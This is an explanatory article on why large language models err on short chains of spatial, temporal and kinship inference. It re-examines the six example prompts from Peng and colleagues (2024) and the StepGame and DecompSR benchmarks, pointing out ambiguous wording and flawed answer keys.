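# How Large Language Models Fail on Short Chains of Spatial, Temporal and Relational Inference

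## What is a short compositional reasoning prompt?

A short compositional reasoning prompt consists of two or three simple facts followed by a question whose answer depends on all of them. A typical example is "Ann is due north of Ben. Ben is due east of Cal. Where is Ann relative to Cal?" Several large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have got such questions wrong, on six example prompts from January 2024 and on much larger test sets since. These errors are surprising because the questions are so short and developers train the models on far more text than any person could read.

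A wrong answer alone does not reveal its cause. The model may have failed to combine the facts, misread one of them, or lacked the knowledge needed to interpret one. The test may also be at fault, for instance when a question has two defensible answers but the answer key contains only one. Distinguishing these cases requires some terms, most of them borrowed from logic.

### Composition, converse and hop

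The simplest case involves functions. A function assigns exactly one output to each input. For example, every person has one (biological) father and one birthday. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) discusses a wrong answer to the question "what is the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father?", although the prompt stated that Frédéric's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas's birthday was 15 April 1771. If g is "father of", f is "birthday of" and x is Frédéric, then g(x) is Nicolas and f(g(x)) is 15 April 1771. Feeding the output of one function into another is called function composition.

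Many everyday relations are not functions, because a parent can have several children and a town can lie north of many others. A relation either holds or does not hold between two things. Composing relations means deriving a relation between A and C from one between A and B and one between B and C. English sometimes has a single word for the result, such as "uncle" for the brother of a parent. Function composition is the special case in which every relation is a function.

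The converse of a relation describes the same pair in the opposite order, so the converse of "north of" is "south of" and the converse of "parent of" is "child of". *A Survey of Qualitative Spatial and Temporal Calculi* (Dylla, Lee and colleagues, 2016) explains that a symbolic reasoning program uses two operations, converse and composition, to derive new facts from stated facts about pairs of things.

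A hop is one stated or remembered fact in the chain that leads to the answer, and k is the number of hops. A chain of k hops needs k − 1 compositions. A one-hop prompt therefore needs no composition, and the model only has to read the fact and perhaps take its converse.

Compass words are vaguer than they look, so the example about Ann is easier to check with exact definitions. In one standard set of directions used in *QSTRBench*, a benchmark of spatial and temporal reasoning (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026), "north of" means exactly on the line running due north, and "north-east of" means anywhere in the quarter of the plane between due north and due east. If Cal is at (0, 0), then Ben, who is due east of Cal, is at (b, 0) for some positive b. Ann is due north of Ben, so Ann is at (b, a) for some positive a. Both of Ann's coordinates are positive, so Ann is north-east of Cal whatever the distances.

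A prompt about ages might read, "Eli is younger than Dana. Eli is older than Fay. Who is older, Dana or Fay?" The two facts do not yet form a chain, because both start from Eli. Taking the converse of the first gives "Dana is older than Eli", so the chain runs from Dana to Eli to Fay. Composing "older than" with "older than" gives "older than", so the answer is Dana.

A kinship example is "Gita is the mother of Hugo. Hugo is the father of Iris. Does Gita have a grandchild?" Mothers and fathers are parents, so Gita is a parent of Hugo and Hugo is a parent of Iris. A parent of a parent is a grandparent, so Gita is a grandparent of Iris. The converse of grandparent is grandchild, so Iris is a grandchild of Gita and the answer is yes. Peng and colleagues give a more cluttered version based on the genealogy in the Gospel of Matthew: Abraham was the father of Isaac, Isaac was the father of Jacob,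 and so on for 39 more sentences, then the question of whether Isaac had any grandchildren. Answering it still takes two hops, but they have to be found among the other sentences.

### One answer or several

Each of these examples has a single answer, but a small change would leave several possible. If Ann is north-east of Ben and Ben is due west of Cal, then Ann must be somewhere to the north of Cal, but she may be north-west, due north or north-east, depending on unstated distances.

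Researchers use a composition table, which lists the relations that can result from composing each pair of relations in a set. The smallest useful table covers moments in time, where one moment must be before, equal to or after another. Its rows give the relation of A to B, its columns the relation of B to C, and its cells the possible relations of A to C.

| A to B | B before C | B equal to C | B after C |
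|---|---|---|---|
| **A before B** | before | before | before, equal or after |
| **A equal to B** | before | equal | after |
| **A after B** | before, equal or after | after | after |

Seven of the table's nine cells hold one relation, and the other two hold all three. For example, if A and C both came before B, then A could have come before C, after it or at the same time. The same table works for ages, with "older", "same age" and "younger" in place of the three time words.

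The entries in a composition table can be checked objectively. Liu and Li (2011), in *On A Semi-Automatic Method for Generating Composition Tables*, explain that a relation belongs in a cell if and only if some arrangement of three objects satisfies it along with the two given relations. Their program draws three objects at random, records which relations hold among them, and repeats until new entries stop appearing.

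Events with duration need a bigger table. Two stretches of time can be related in 13 ways, such as "meets" (one ends exactly as the other begins) and "overlaps", so the table has 169 cells. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on event order, gives examples of both extremes: "meets" composed with "meets" yields only "before", while "before" composed with "after" allows all 13 relations. "Overlaps" composed with "overlaps" falls in between, yielding "before", "meets" or "overlaps". When a cell holds several relations, a model makes a mistake if it names exactly one, and a prompt that requires it to do so is flawed.

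### Why researchers use these prompts as tests

The main advantage of these prompts is that a program can compute the right answer. *DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) contains more than five million direction problems, each generated from a random walk of k steps that never visits the same grid point twice. Each step becomes a sentence in the story, the question concerns two of the points, and their positions on the grid give the answer. A separate logic solver then checks the items. Because the walk never revisits a point, the question requires all k hops, which was not the case in every earlier dataset.

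Such prompts also require little outside knowledge, though the Gita example does not state that a parent's parent is a grandparent. Cohn and Blackwell reduce the need for outside knowledge further by first describing every relation in the prompt. They then give the relation of x to y and of y to z, and ask which relations x could have to z. An answer counts as correct only if it names every possible relation and no others. A blind guess at the right set has a one in seven chance of success with three relations, and a one in 511 chance with nine directions.

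Models perform differently even on the small table above. Cohn and Blackwell asked 32 models 15 questions about before, equal and after. They ran one model at two settings, which made 33 runs, and 16 of those were perfect. Kimi K2 got 14 questions right but answered that if x is later than y and y is later than z, x could stand in any of the three relations to z.

A prompt can supply the facts needed to answer a question, such as that Nicolas was Chopin's father and when Nicolas's birthday was, or it can ask the question alone and leave the model to recall both facts from training. If the model has to recall them, a wrong date may mean only that it never learned the date. Even when the prompt states the facts, a model may ignore them and use what it already knows about a famous family like Chopin's, which invented people prevent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing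 Returns*, went further and supplied both a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers and a list of the words to look up. The model only had to fetch each number and add it to a running total, so errors on that task cannot come from missing facts or a bad plan.

Testers hope to find two abilities, known in the study of language as systematicity and productivity. Systematicity is the ability to combine known parts in new ways, as when someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat", an example that *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) takes from the philosophical literature. Productivity is the ability to apply known rules to longer or deeper cases than any seen before. McPheat and colleagues test systematicity by replacing direction words with made-up ones that the prompt introduces through examples, and they test productivity by raising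 k.

Both terms belong to debates about compositionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) states the principle that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine the meaning of the whole. Peng and colleagues warn that compositionality is a much broader and looser idea than composition, which is one specific mathematical operation. Experiments on compositional generalisation, the handling of new combinations of learned parts, concern compositionality.

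### How a language model produces its answer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the list at every position with a weighted average of information from other positions, where the weights depend on how well the positions match. Attention can therefore bring information about Nicolas to the place where the question mentions Chopin's father. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A fixed procedure chooses one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Peng and colleagues point out that this continues even when no candidate has a high probability, so a model with no good answer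 still gives an answer. If the reply begins with the answer, the model has to combine the facts inside its layers before it produces the first word.

Chain of thought, intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, loosens that constraint. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, obtained it by putting a few worked solutions in the prompt. In one of their examples, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when asked directly, but after seeing a worked solution to another problem, it wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Accuracy stayed about the same as without reasoning when the model printed a row of dots before answering or gave its reasoning after the answer, so the benefit did not come merely from producing more text. Chain of thought helps with composition because the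 model can write down the intermediate answer and use it in the next step. When asked which country Alan Turing was born in, a model that first writes "London" needs only a one-hop lookup to find that London is in the UK.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce a long chain of thought before it answers, without the user having to ask for one. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as generating a reasoning text from the question, then an answer from the question and that text together. This reasoning can make a large difference to accuracy. On the full QSTRBench, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote an average of 4,149 tokens per question and scored 0.90, while its successor GPT-5.1, which adjusts how much it reasons, wrote 24 tokens and scored 0.22. Because those are different models, the comparison is loose, but Sinha and colleagues provide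 a closer one. DeepSeek-V3, answering without a chain of thought, failed at even four steps of their running-total task in a single reply, whereas R1, the reasoning version of the same model, could carry out more than 100. A report that a model fails at composition is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the model wrote out its steps.

### A yardstick for longer chains

Some loss of accuracy is expected on longer chains because each added step can introduce an error. As a simple baseline, if each of k steps succeeded independently with probability p, accuracy would be p^k.

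| Success per step (p) | 2 steps | 3 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.03 |

If a model answers 95% of one-hop questions correctly, accumulated slips alone predict about 90% accuracy on two-hop questions. Accuracy of 60% would point to a special difficulty in putting the facts together. One-hop questions involve no composition, so accuracy on them, p, measures only how well the model reads. The shortfall from p^k on k-hop questions is therefore a rough measure of the accuracy lost in combining facts.

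The yardstick rests on strong assumptions, two of which *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states formally: failures at different steps are independent, and the final answer is correct if and only if every step is. The second can easily fail in real tests, because a model that swaps north and south twice can still reach the right answer, and a blind guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time.

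The steps may also not be independent. A model might handle nine prompts in ten flawlessly and misread every fact in the tenth. Its success rate per step would be 0.90, and so would its accuracy on chains of any length, well above what the yardstick predicts. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) uses the general rule that the chance of getting every step right is the product of the chances of getting each step right, given that the earlier ones were right. This product reduces to p^k only when those chances are all equal.

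Whether accuracy stays the same from step to step depends on the set-up. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step fell as their running-total task went on. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models they tested without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first step, but more than half of its runs contained an error within 15 steps. The model's own earlier mistakes were part of the cause. When the experimenters planted wrong totals in the earlier conversation, accuracy on later steps fell, though not in reasoning models. By contrast, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports an error rate per step that stayed stable as a disk-moving puzzle grew. The researchers tested each step in isolation, starting from a correct position, so earlier mistakes could not affect it.

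## What did the six prompts of January 2024 show?

The six prompts come from an appendix to Peng and colleagues' paper, which discusses the Chopin question. The paper is about hallucination, when a model gives answers that conflict with its prompt or training data. Binghui Peng suspected that models hallucinate because transformers lack the "capability of composition", according to *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*, a January 2025 article in Quanta Magazine. Most of the paper consists of proofs about what the architecture cannot do, and the appendix adds examples of commercial chatbots failing very small puzzles.

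Peng and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard on two prompts about space, two about time and two about family. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, and Bard was Google's chatbot at the time. They ran the tests before 21 January 2024. They allowed the models to reason step by step but printed only the final answers, which they describe as typical. The table shortens the prompts slightly.

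| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fayes is west of Xaive and south of Ken. Jill is north of Ken. Where is Ken relative to Xaive? | east | north-east | not enough information | north-west |
| Amy is south-west of Ben. Cindy is directly north of Ben and north-east of Amy. Which is Amy further from, Ben or Cindy? | Ben | Ben | Ben | Cindy |
| Jan's birthday is one year after Nancy. Nancy is seven years older than John. What is the age difference between Jan and John? | 8 days | 8 years | 8 years | 6 years |
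| Alice is Bob's younger sister. Bob is Tim's elder brother. Is Alice younger than Tim? | yes | yes | yes | not enough information |
| Aig is Bef's son. Caf is Aig's son. Does Aig have any grandchildren? | yes | yes | yes | not enough information |
| Aya is Bob's father. Charlie is Cindy's father. Bob is Cindy's mother. Does Aya have a grandchild? | not enough information | yes | no | yes |

Only one of the 18 answers, GPT-4's "yes" about Aya, matches the key. The version of the paper that appeared at the 2024 Conference on Language Modeling gives a later cut-off for the experiments, 26 March 2024, and differs in one answer. In that version, GPT-4 correctly replies that the facts about Alice and Tim are not enough to answer the question. That raises the score to two out of 18, although every model is still described in the text as failing both prompts about time.

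### Directions and distances

We can check the first answer with coordinates. If Xaive is at (0, 0) and "west" means due west, Fayes is at (−a, 0) for some positive a. Fayes is due south of Ken, so Ken is at (−a, b) for some positive b, which is north-west of Xaive. The sentence about Jill is irrelevant.

GPT-4's answer, "north-east", is correct on north–south but reversed on east–west. Oddly, the east–west part is the easier one. The prompt gives the position of Fayes relative to Xaive, which can be used as stated, whereas "Fayes is south of Ken" must first be converted to "Ken is north of Fayes". A model that took the converse of both facts would get "east" from one and "north" from the other, which matches GPT-4's answer. GPT-3.5's answer, "east", contains the same reversal and omits the northward step.

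Bard's "not enough information" is harder to fault. Suppose Fayes lives 10 km west and 2 km south of Xaive. Most people would still say that Fayes lives to the west. If Ken lives 1 km due north of Fayes, he is 1 km further south than Xaive, so "north-west" is false. The answer key is correct only if "west" means due west, which the prompt does not specify. The other spatial prompt uses "directly north" for an exact line, which gives a reader some reason to take plain "west" more loosely. Bard may have given its answer for a worse reason, such as losing track of the names.

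The prompt about Amy has no such problem. If Ben is at (0, 0), Amy at (−p, −q) and Cindy at (0, c), with p, q and c all positive, then Amy's squared distance is p² + q² to Ben and p² + (q + c)² to Cindy. The second is always larger, so Amy is further from Cindy whatever the distances. Here south-west means any direction between due south and due west. If it meant an exact diagonal, the prompt would contradict itself, because Ben and Cindy would lie on the same diagonal line through Amy, and Cindy could not be directly north of Ben.

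All three models wrongly answered "Ben", but the prompt is a poor test of composition. Combining "Amy is south-west of Ben" with "Cindy is directly north of Ben" shows that Cindy is north-east of Amy, which the prompt already states. The remaining step is to compare two distances, which requires a sketch or a little geometry. The models may have failed at that step, or they may have answered a different question, which of the two is nearer to Amy. Because the question offers only two names, the answer "Ben" is consistent with both explanations.

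### Birth dates and ages

If Nancy was born in year N, then Jan was born in N + 1 and John in N + 7, so Jan and John are six years apart. GPT-4 and Bard answered eight years, which is 7 + 1 instead of 7 − 1.

Eight would be correct if Jan were a year older than Nancy. The wording makes that mistake easy because it describes one gap with "after" and the other with "older than", which run in opposite directions. A person born after Nancy is younger than Nancy. A model that treats both phrases as meaning "more" will add the numbers, using both facts but misreading the direction of one. It could also have read both facts correctly and lost the directions when it combined them. The final answer is the same in both cases.

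GPT-3.5 answered "8 days", which is the same sum with a unit that nothing in the prompt supports. The prompt is also awkwardly worded. A birthday normally means a day of the year, so "Jan's birthday is one year after Nancy" makes sense only as a statement about dates of birth. The prompt therefore tests the interpretation of an odd sentence as well as arithmetic, but the answer of eight years is still wrong, because no reasonable reading makes Jan older than Nancy.

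In the prompt about Alice, Bob is older than both Alice and Tim, and no fact compares Alice with Tim. Alice's birth is therefore after Bob's, and Bob's is before Tim's. For that combination, the composition table for moments in time allows all three relations, so Alice could be younger than Tim, older than Tim or the same age.

The answer "yes" would be correct if Bob were Tim's younger brother, because Alice would then be younger than Bob, and Bob younger than Tim. So the models may have reversed the second fact. Or they may have relied only on the word "younger" being applied to Alice in both the prompt and the question. They may also have inferred that the facts allowed several answers and still given the one that sounded most natural. The appendix includes none of the reasoning that could distinguish between these explanations.

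### Parents and grandchildren

Bef is a parent of Aig, and Aig is a parent of Caf, so Caf is Bef's grandchild. But the question is about Aig, and the prompt gives no information about whether Caf or any other child of Aig has children, so the answer in the key is "not enough information".

All three models said yes, which would have been correct if the question had been about Bef. Plausibly, they combined the two facts correctly, found a grandchild, and attributed it to the wrong person. If so, they failed in matching the result to the question, which is a different weakness from the one the appendix sets out to illustrate.

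The last prompt does have a definite answer that requires composition. Aya is a parent of Bob and Bob is a parent of Cindy, so Cindy is Aya's grandchild. Charlie is a distraction. GPT-4 answered correctly, GPT-3.5 asked for more information and Bard answered no. Of the wrong answers in the table, these two look most like a failure to combine facts, but Bob's name makes the result harder to interpret. Bob is usually a man's name, so a model might treat the third sentence, which makes Bob a mother, as a mistake and lose the only link between Aya and Cindy. The correct answer does not depend on Bob's sex, but naming the mother Barbara would make the prompt a better test of composition.

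Even GPT-4's correct answer, about Aya, is weak evidence that it can compose, because a habit of answering yes would have produced the same result. Three of the six prompts ask a yes-or-no question, and in January GPT-4 answered yes to all three, which was right for Aya and wrong for Alice and Aig. Across the three models, seven of the nine replies to these questions were "yes". The later version of GPT-4 changed its answer about Alice, but a single changed answer is only weak evidence against such a habit.

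### Reversed facts or unjoined facts?

Nine of the 17 wrong answers would be right if one stated fact were reversed or if the question were about a different person. They are GPT-4's "north-east", the two answers of eight years, and the six mistaken replies of "yes" about Alice and Aig. The answer "8 days" would also qualify if its unit were years. Most of these answers appear to draw on both facts. This fits a model that combines facts but loses track of who has which role in a relation better than it fits a model that cannot combine facts at all.

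I would not rely much on the count, because six of the nine answers are "yes", and a tendency to agree explains those just as well.

One-hop questions would have helped identify the causes of the errors. Asking GPT-4 who was older, Jan or Nancy, would have shown whether it misread the first fact about them. Asking Bard to name Cindy's parents would have shown whether it accepted that her mother was called Bob.

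### How strong is the evidence?

Peng and colleagues call the prompts "anecdotal evidence" in their discussion, which seems right. In the abstract, they claim more boldly that the inability to compose functions is "already empirically present when the domains are quite small". Their own support for that claim is the examples in the appendix, where they also refer readers to a fuller empirical study, *Faith and Fate*, earlier work by Nouha Dziri and colleagues on multiplication and logic puzzles.

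The main problem is that the researchers chose the prompts to illustrate a difficulty and do not say how many others they tried. A model that got nine such prompts in ten right would still fail an average of six out of 60. The word "typical" might mean that a model gave the printed answer in most of its attempts at that prompt, but the appendix reports neither the number of attempts nor how often each answer came up. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether GPT-4's two replies about Alice differ because OpenAI changed the model between January and March or because the same model gives different answers on different occasions.

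The researchers also did not vary the prompts. Using invented names throughout and "due west" instead of "west" would have resolved two of the complaints above. They could also have varied the directions. The facts about Fayes, Xaive and Ken have four versions, depending on whether Fayes is east or west of Xaive and whether Ken is north or south of Fayes, and each version has a different diagonal as its answer. Across the four versions, a model that always replied "north-east" would be right once, while one that reversed east and west would be wrong every time, in a predictable way.

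There is also no human baseline, so nobody has shown that these short prompts are all easy for people. Most adults would presumably get the Jan and John prompts right if they took a moment to think. I am less sure about the Alice prompt, where a hurried reader might say yes, or the Amy prompt, which many people would want to work out on paper.

The examples also do not fully match the theorem they accompany, which concerns a single transformer layer composing functions with large domains. A composed function always has exactly one value, but the prompts about Alice and Aig have no single answer, so they are not cases of function composition. They test whether a model detects that the facts do not determine an answer. Only the prompts about Ken, Jan and Aya, which account for nine of the 18 replies, require a composition and have one answer in the key.

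### The same puzzles with other names

In *Limits of Deep Learning*, Zubić, Soldá and colleagues (2024) used three prompts with the same structure but new names. They tested GPT-4 again, along with its successor GPT-4o, Mamba and Jamba, and gave the models no worked examples. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention to look back at earlier words. Jamba combines the two methods.

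| Prompt, shortened | Jamba | Mamba | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rectangle is west of the pentagon and south of the square. Where is the square relative to the pentagon? | east | north-east | north-east | north | north-west |
| Anne is Erwin's younger sister. Erwin is Daniel's elder brother. Is Anne younger than Daniel? | yes | yes | yes | yes | not enough information |
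| Alan is Marco's son. Joe is Alan's son. Does Alan have any grandchildren? | yes | yes | no | no | not enough information |

All 12 answers differ from the answer key. The shapes prompt contained two irrelevant sentences, one more than the version about Ken, and GPT-4 again answered "north-east". The repeated error makes a one-off slip less likely, although "west" is imprecise in this version too.

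The family prompt gave a less stable result. GPT-4 had said that Aig had grandchildren, but it said that Alan had none, although the facts have the same structure. "No" would be correct under the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not stated as false. A database that listed everyone in the family would justify that assumption, but two sentences about three people do not. GPT-4 therefore gave opposite wrong answers to logically equivalent questions. The difference could be due to the names, the model version or chance.

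Zubić and colleagues also ran larger tests, typically with 500 questions per dataset, and the results show that a single example reveals little about a failure rate. GPT-4o got the shapes prompt wrong but answered 80.8% of questions correctly on SpaRTUN, a set of short stories about the positions of objects. GPT-4 scored 61.4% on the same set. On Temporal-NLI, which asks whether one statement about time follows from another, GPT-4o scored 79.4% and GPT-4 scored 77.2%. The test questions differ from the example prompts, and a typical Temporal-NLI item gives only one premise, so the scores are an imperfect measure of composition. They do show that GPT-4o does not routinely fail at spatial questions.

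Nobody appears to have published a re-run of the six original prompts on models from 2025 or 2026. A re-run would need fresh names and wording, because the prompts and their answers have been public since early 2024 and newer models' training data may include them. The closest recent evidence on the prompt about Alice comes from Cohn and Blackwell's questions about "before", "equal" and "after", which pose the same kind of composition in abstract form. About half the runs contained no mistakes.

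## Where do chains of directions and positions go wrong?

Large sets of computer-generated questions can show how often models fail and how failures increase with the length of the chain, which six hand-picked prompts cannot. On DecompSR, one of the most careful of these tests, five models that answered at least 97% of one-hop direction questions correctly got only 50% to 67% of two-hop questions right. Some of this drop probably occurs because the prompts leave out a rule about distances that the test relies on, rather than because the models fail to combine facts.

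### From bAbI to StepGame

bAbI, a 2015 collection of 20 question-answering tasks, was an early test of this kind, including one task about relative positions and one about finding a path. By 2020 the best model solved both almost perfectly. In *StepGame*, Shi, Zhang and Lipani (2022) attributed this success to faults in the tasks. Most test questions also appeared in the training data, every text named the same four objects, and no answer depended on more than two sentences.

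Their replacement, StepGame, links k + 1 objects in a chain and picks one of eight directions at random for each link. Online workers supplied many ways of wording each direction, including clock positions such as "at 6 o'clock" for "below". The k sentences appear in random order, followed by a question about where one object is relative to another. The nine possible answers are the eight directions and "same place", since a chain can double back on itself. A harder version adds distractors, such as side branches and separate chains.

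A question about a StepGame story with k facts can take fewer than k hops to answer, because the program picks the two objects in the question at random. If every pair is equally likely, the two objects in a ten-fact story are only four hops apart on average.

Two years later, Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024), in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reported a more serious fault. Of the 214 sentence patterns, 14 did not match the direction they were meant to express. For example, one pattern meant to place the first object below the second instead placed the second at the bottom of the first. At least one faulty pattern appeared in 7.64% of one-fact stories and 54.29% of ten-fact stories. The ten-fact figure is close to the 55% expected if each sentence independently had a 7.64% chance of being faulty.

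Because of these faults, even a model that reasoned perfectly would have scored lower on longer stories, the same effect the test was meant to measure. It would have lost marks only when a faulty sentence lay on the path between the two objects in the question. Earlier studies had scored ChatGPT on this flawed version of the test.

GPT-4 still did worse on longer chains after the data was corrected. It correctly answered all of the one-fact questions, 70% of the two-fact questions and 25% of the ten-fact questions, though these figures are rough because there were only 20 questions at each length. Reading the sentences was not the main obstacle, at least for Davinci, a version of GPT-3. When Davinci only translated the stories into symbols and a logic program did the reasoning, this combination made two errors in 1,000 questions. On its own, Davinci answered only 42% of two-fact questions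 correctly.

Li and colleagues then gave the models a written procedure: put the first object at (0, 0), find a sentence that mentions it, restate the direction simply, and add a fixed offset to get the next object's coordinates. GPT-4's score on ten-fact questions rose from 25% to 65%. It reached 95% when GPT-4 first searched for the right sequence of links, keeping several partial routes open. The procedure helped the model write out its steps, but the offsets also gave it the length of each step, which the ordinary prompt had omitted, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

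### DecompSR's scores

DecompSR, first released in November 2025 and later revised, fixes StepGame's problem with chain length. Because its random walks never revisit a point, every question needs all k facts. Each question has one of eight answers, so a blind guess is right with a probability of about 0.125. McPheat and colleagues asked 200 questions at each length from one to ten hops, and at 20, 50 and 100. The standard prompt contained five examples with answers but no reasoning.

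The table gives the share of correct answers for five of the models. The last row is the p^k yardstick for a model that gets 99% of single steps right.

| Model | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 5 hops | 10 hops | 20 hops | 50 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
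| o1 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| o4-mini | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 0.99^k | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.61 |

Every model falls well below the yardstick at two hops, so accumulated reading errors cannot explain the drop. Such errors would also produce a steadier decline, but DeepSeek-R1 loses 32 points from one hop to two and only five more from two to five.

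GPT-4o wrote about six tokens per reply, only enough for an answer, so its scores measure composition without written steps. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini averaged 594 tokens at two hops and 2,277 at ten. Claude's scores are harder to interpret because the researchers capped its replies at 512 tokens. If Claude's reasoning was anywhere near as long as o4-mini's, the cap would have cut off many of its longer answers.

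The strongest models tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, stayed much more accurate than the others at ten hops, but their accuracy dropped markedly at 50 and approached the guessing rate at 100. McPheat and colleagues describe all the other reasoning models as near the guessing rate at ten hops, which understates the accuracy of o4-mini (0.52) and the related o3-mini (0.43).

The models made few one-hop errors, and most models missed the same questions, which suggests a problem with the wording. GPT-4o and o4-mini both placed an object in the "front right corner" at the lower right, but the answer key has the upper right. A person who pictures the front as the nearer side would also choose the lower right. On another question, DeepSeek-R1 gave the direction of the second object from the first instead of the first from the second.

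### Finding the next fact

Shuffling the sentences hurt o4-mini far more than adding steps did. It scored 0.80 at ten hops and 0.69 at 50 with the facts in order, but 0.65 and 0.16 with them shuffled. A score of 0.69 at 50 hops corresponds to a success rate of about 0.993 per step. The model could evidently combine dozens of facts when each sentence followed from the last, and much of its trouble with long stories came from searching for the next link. GPT-4o benefited much less from order, scoring 0.24 at ten hops with the facts in order and 0.20 with them shuffled.

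Distractors had a smaller effect at moderate lengths. They lowered o4-mini's score on ordered stories from 0.80 to 0.73 at ten hops, but from 0.69 to 0.39 at 50 hops. Replacing the usual codes with people's names, British cities or nonsense words made little difference to either model's performance.

Invented direction words hurt performance much more. The prompt showed each example story twice, once with words such as "voure" and "meanion" and once in ordinary English, and then gave a question using only the invented words. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.99 to 0.37 at one hop and from 0.60 to 0.14 at two. McPheat and colleagues conclude that the model lacks systematicity.

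The one-hop score suggests that GPT-4o had mostly failed to learn the words. If it read 37% of single facts correctly, multiplying the accuracies for two facts predicts a two-hop score of 0.14, which matches the observed score but is also close to guessing. The printed examples would have confused a careful reader too, because "voure" stands for "right" in one sentence and "below" in another, and two more of the 25 sentence pairs contain similar contradictions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the model could have combined the words once it knew them.

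Results from the translated versions should be read with the same caution. In Swedish, o4-mini scored only 0.30 on one-hop questions, against 0.99 in English and 0.95 in Hindi. GPT-4o scored 0.82 on the same Swedish questions. One-hop questions don't require composition, so composition can't explain o4-mini's low score. Its mistakes may come from the vocabulary or the form of its answers. One worked example in the Swedish prompt also has "upper left" where the English has "lower left", which makes its stated answer wrong.

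### Letting a solver do the combining

To separate reading from reasoning, McPheat and colleagues asked models only to translate each story into symbolic facts, which a logic solver then combined. At ten hops, GPT-4o scored 0.90 with the solver and 0.21 without it. With the solver, its accuracy fell to 0.81 at 20 hops, 0.56 at 50 and 0.24 at 100.

From those figures, GPT-4o's accuracy per sentence works out to about 99% at every length from ten to 100, which fits the yardstick well. The one-hop score of 0.88 does not fit, so some translations went wrong for reasons unrelated to length. Other models varied widely. At ten hops, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 0.9 and Kimi K2 about 0.2.

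GPT-4o could read these stories well enough to answer far more questions than it did. The solver combined the steps, but it also supplied the length of each step, which the model lacked when it worked alone. The model's failures may therefore not be due to composition alone.

### How long is a step?

The solver treats "right" as a move of (1, 0), "above" as (0, 1) and "upper-right" as (1, 1). It relies on the unit-step assumption that every stated direction means one step of equal length on a grid. The English, Hindi and Swedish prompts all explain how to read clock positions and compass words, but none mentions the length of a step.

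In a slightly simplified version of one question that o4-mini got wrong, XFM is below XAJ, XJR is at the top left of XFM, and the task is to find where XJR is relative to XAJ. If XAJ is at (0, 0), then XFM is at (0, −a) and XJR is at (−b, c − a), where a, b and c are positive. XJR is certainly to the left of XAJ, but it could be lower-left, left or upper-left, depending on whether c is smaller than, equal to or larger than a.

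The answer in the key, "left", is correct if a and c both equal 1. The reply, "lower-left", is correct if XFM is far below XAJ. Strictly, the prompt is underdetermined, meaning its facts fit more than one answer, so the right reply is "not enough information".

Many DecompSR questions are underdetermined unless all steps are assumed to be the same length. Of the 56 forms of two-step walk that never return to the starting point, 24 (43%) have this problem. In these walks, one step partly undoes the other, such as a step down followed by a step up and to the left, which leaves three possible answers. If the forms are equally common, a model that reasoned perfectly but did not assume equal steps would score 0.57 at two hops by declining to answer these questions, or about 0.71 by guessing among the three possibilities. GPT-4o scored 0.60, o1 0.65 and DeepSeek-R1 0.67.

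This does not prove that the models' errors came from those questions. The revised paper allows a small check, because it prints one right and one wrong answer, chosen at random, for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and o4-mini at each length up to five hops. At two hops, all three right answers are to questions with a single possible answer, and all three wrong ones are to underdetermined questions. Between two and five hops, nine of the 12 wrong answers are compatible with the stated facts, but in four of those nine, any direction would have been compatible.

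The other three wrong answers are mistakes under any interpretation. For example, GPT-4o answered "left" to a two-hop question whose facts put one object somewhere lower than the other.

Results on longer chains also show that missing step lengths cannot fully explain the models' scores. At three hops, 264 of the 368 possible walks are underdetermined, so a perfect reasoner that guessed among the compatible answers would average no more than about 0.52. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.67 and o4-mini 0.75, so they must often have treated the steps as equal. They could have picked up this rule from the prompt, since the answers to three of its five worked examples follow only if the steps are equal. Ambiguity alone cannot explain GPT-4o's low score of 0.35 at three hops unless the model declined to answer, and its responses were rarely long enough for that.

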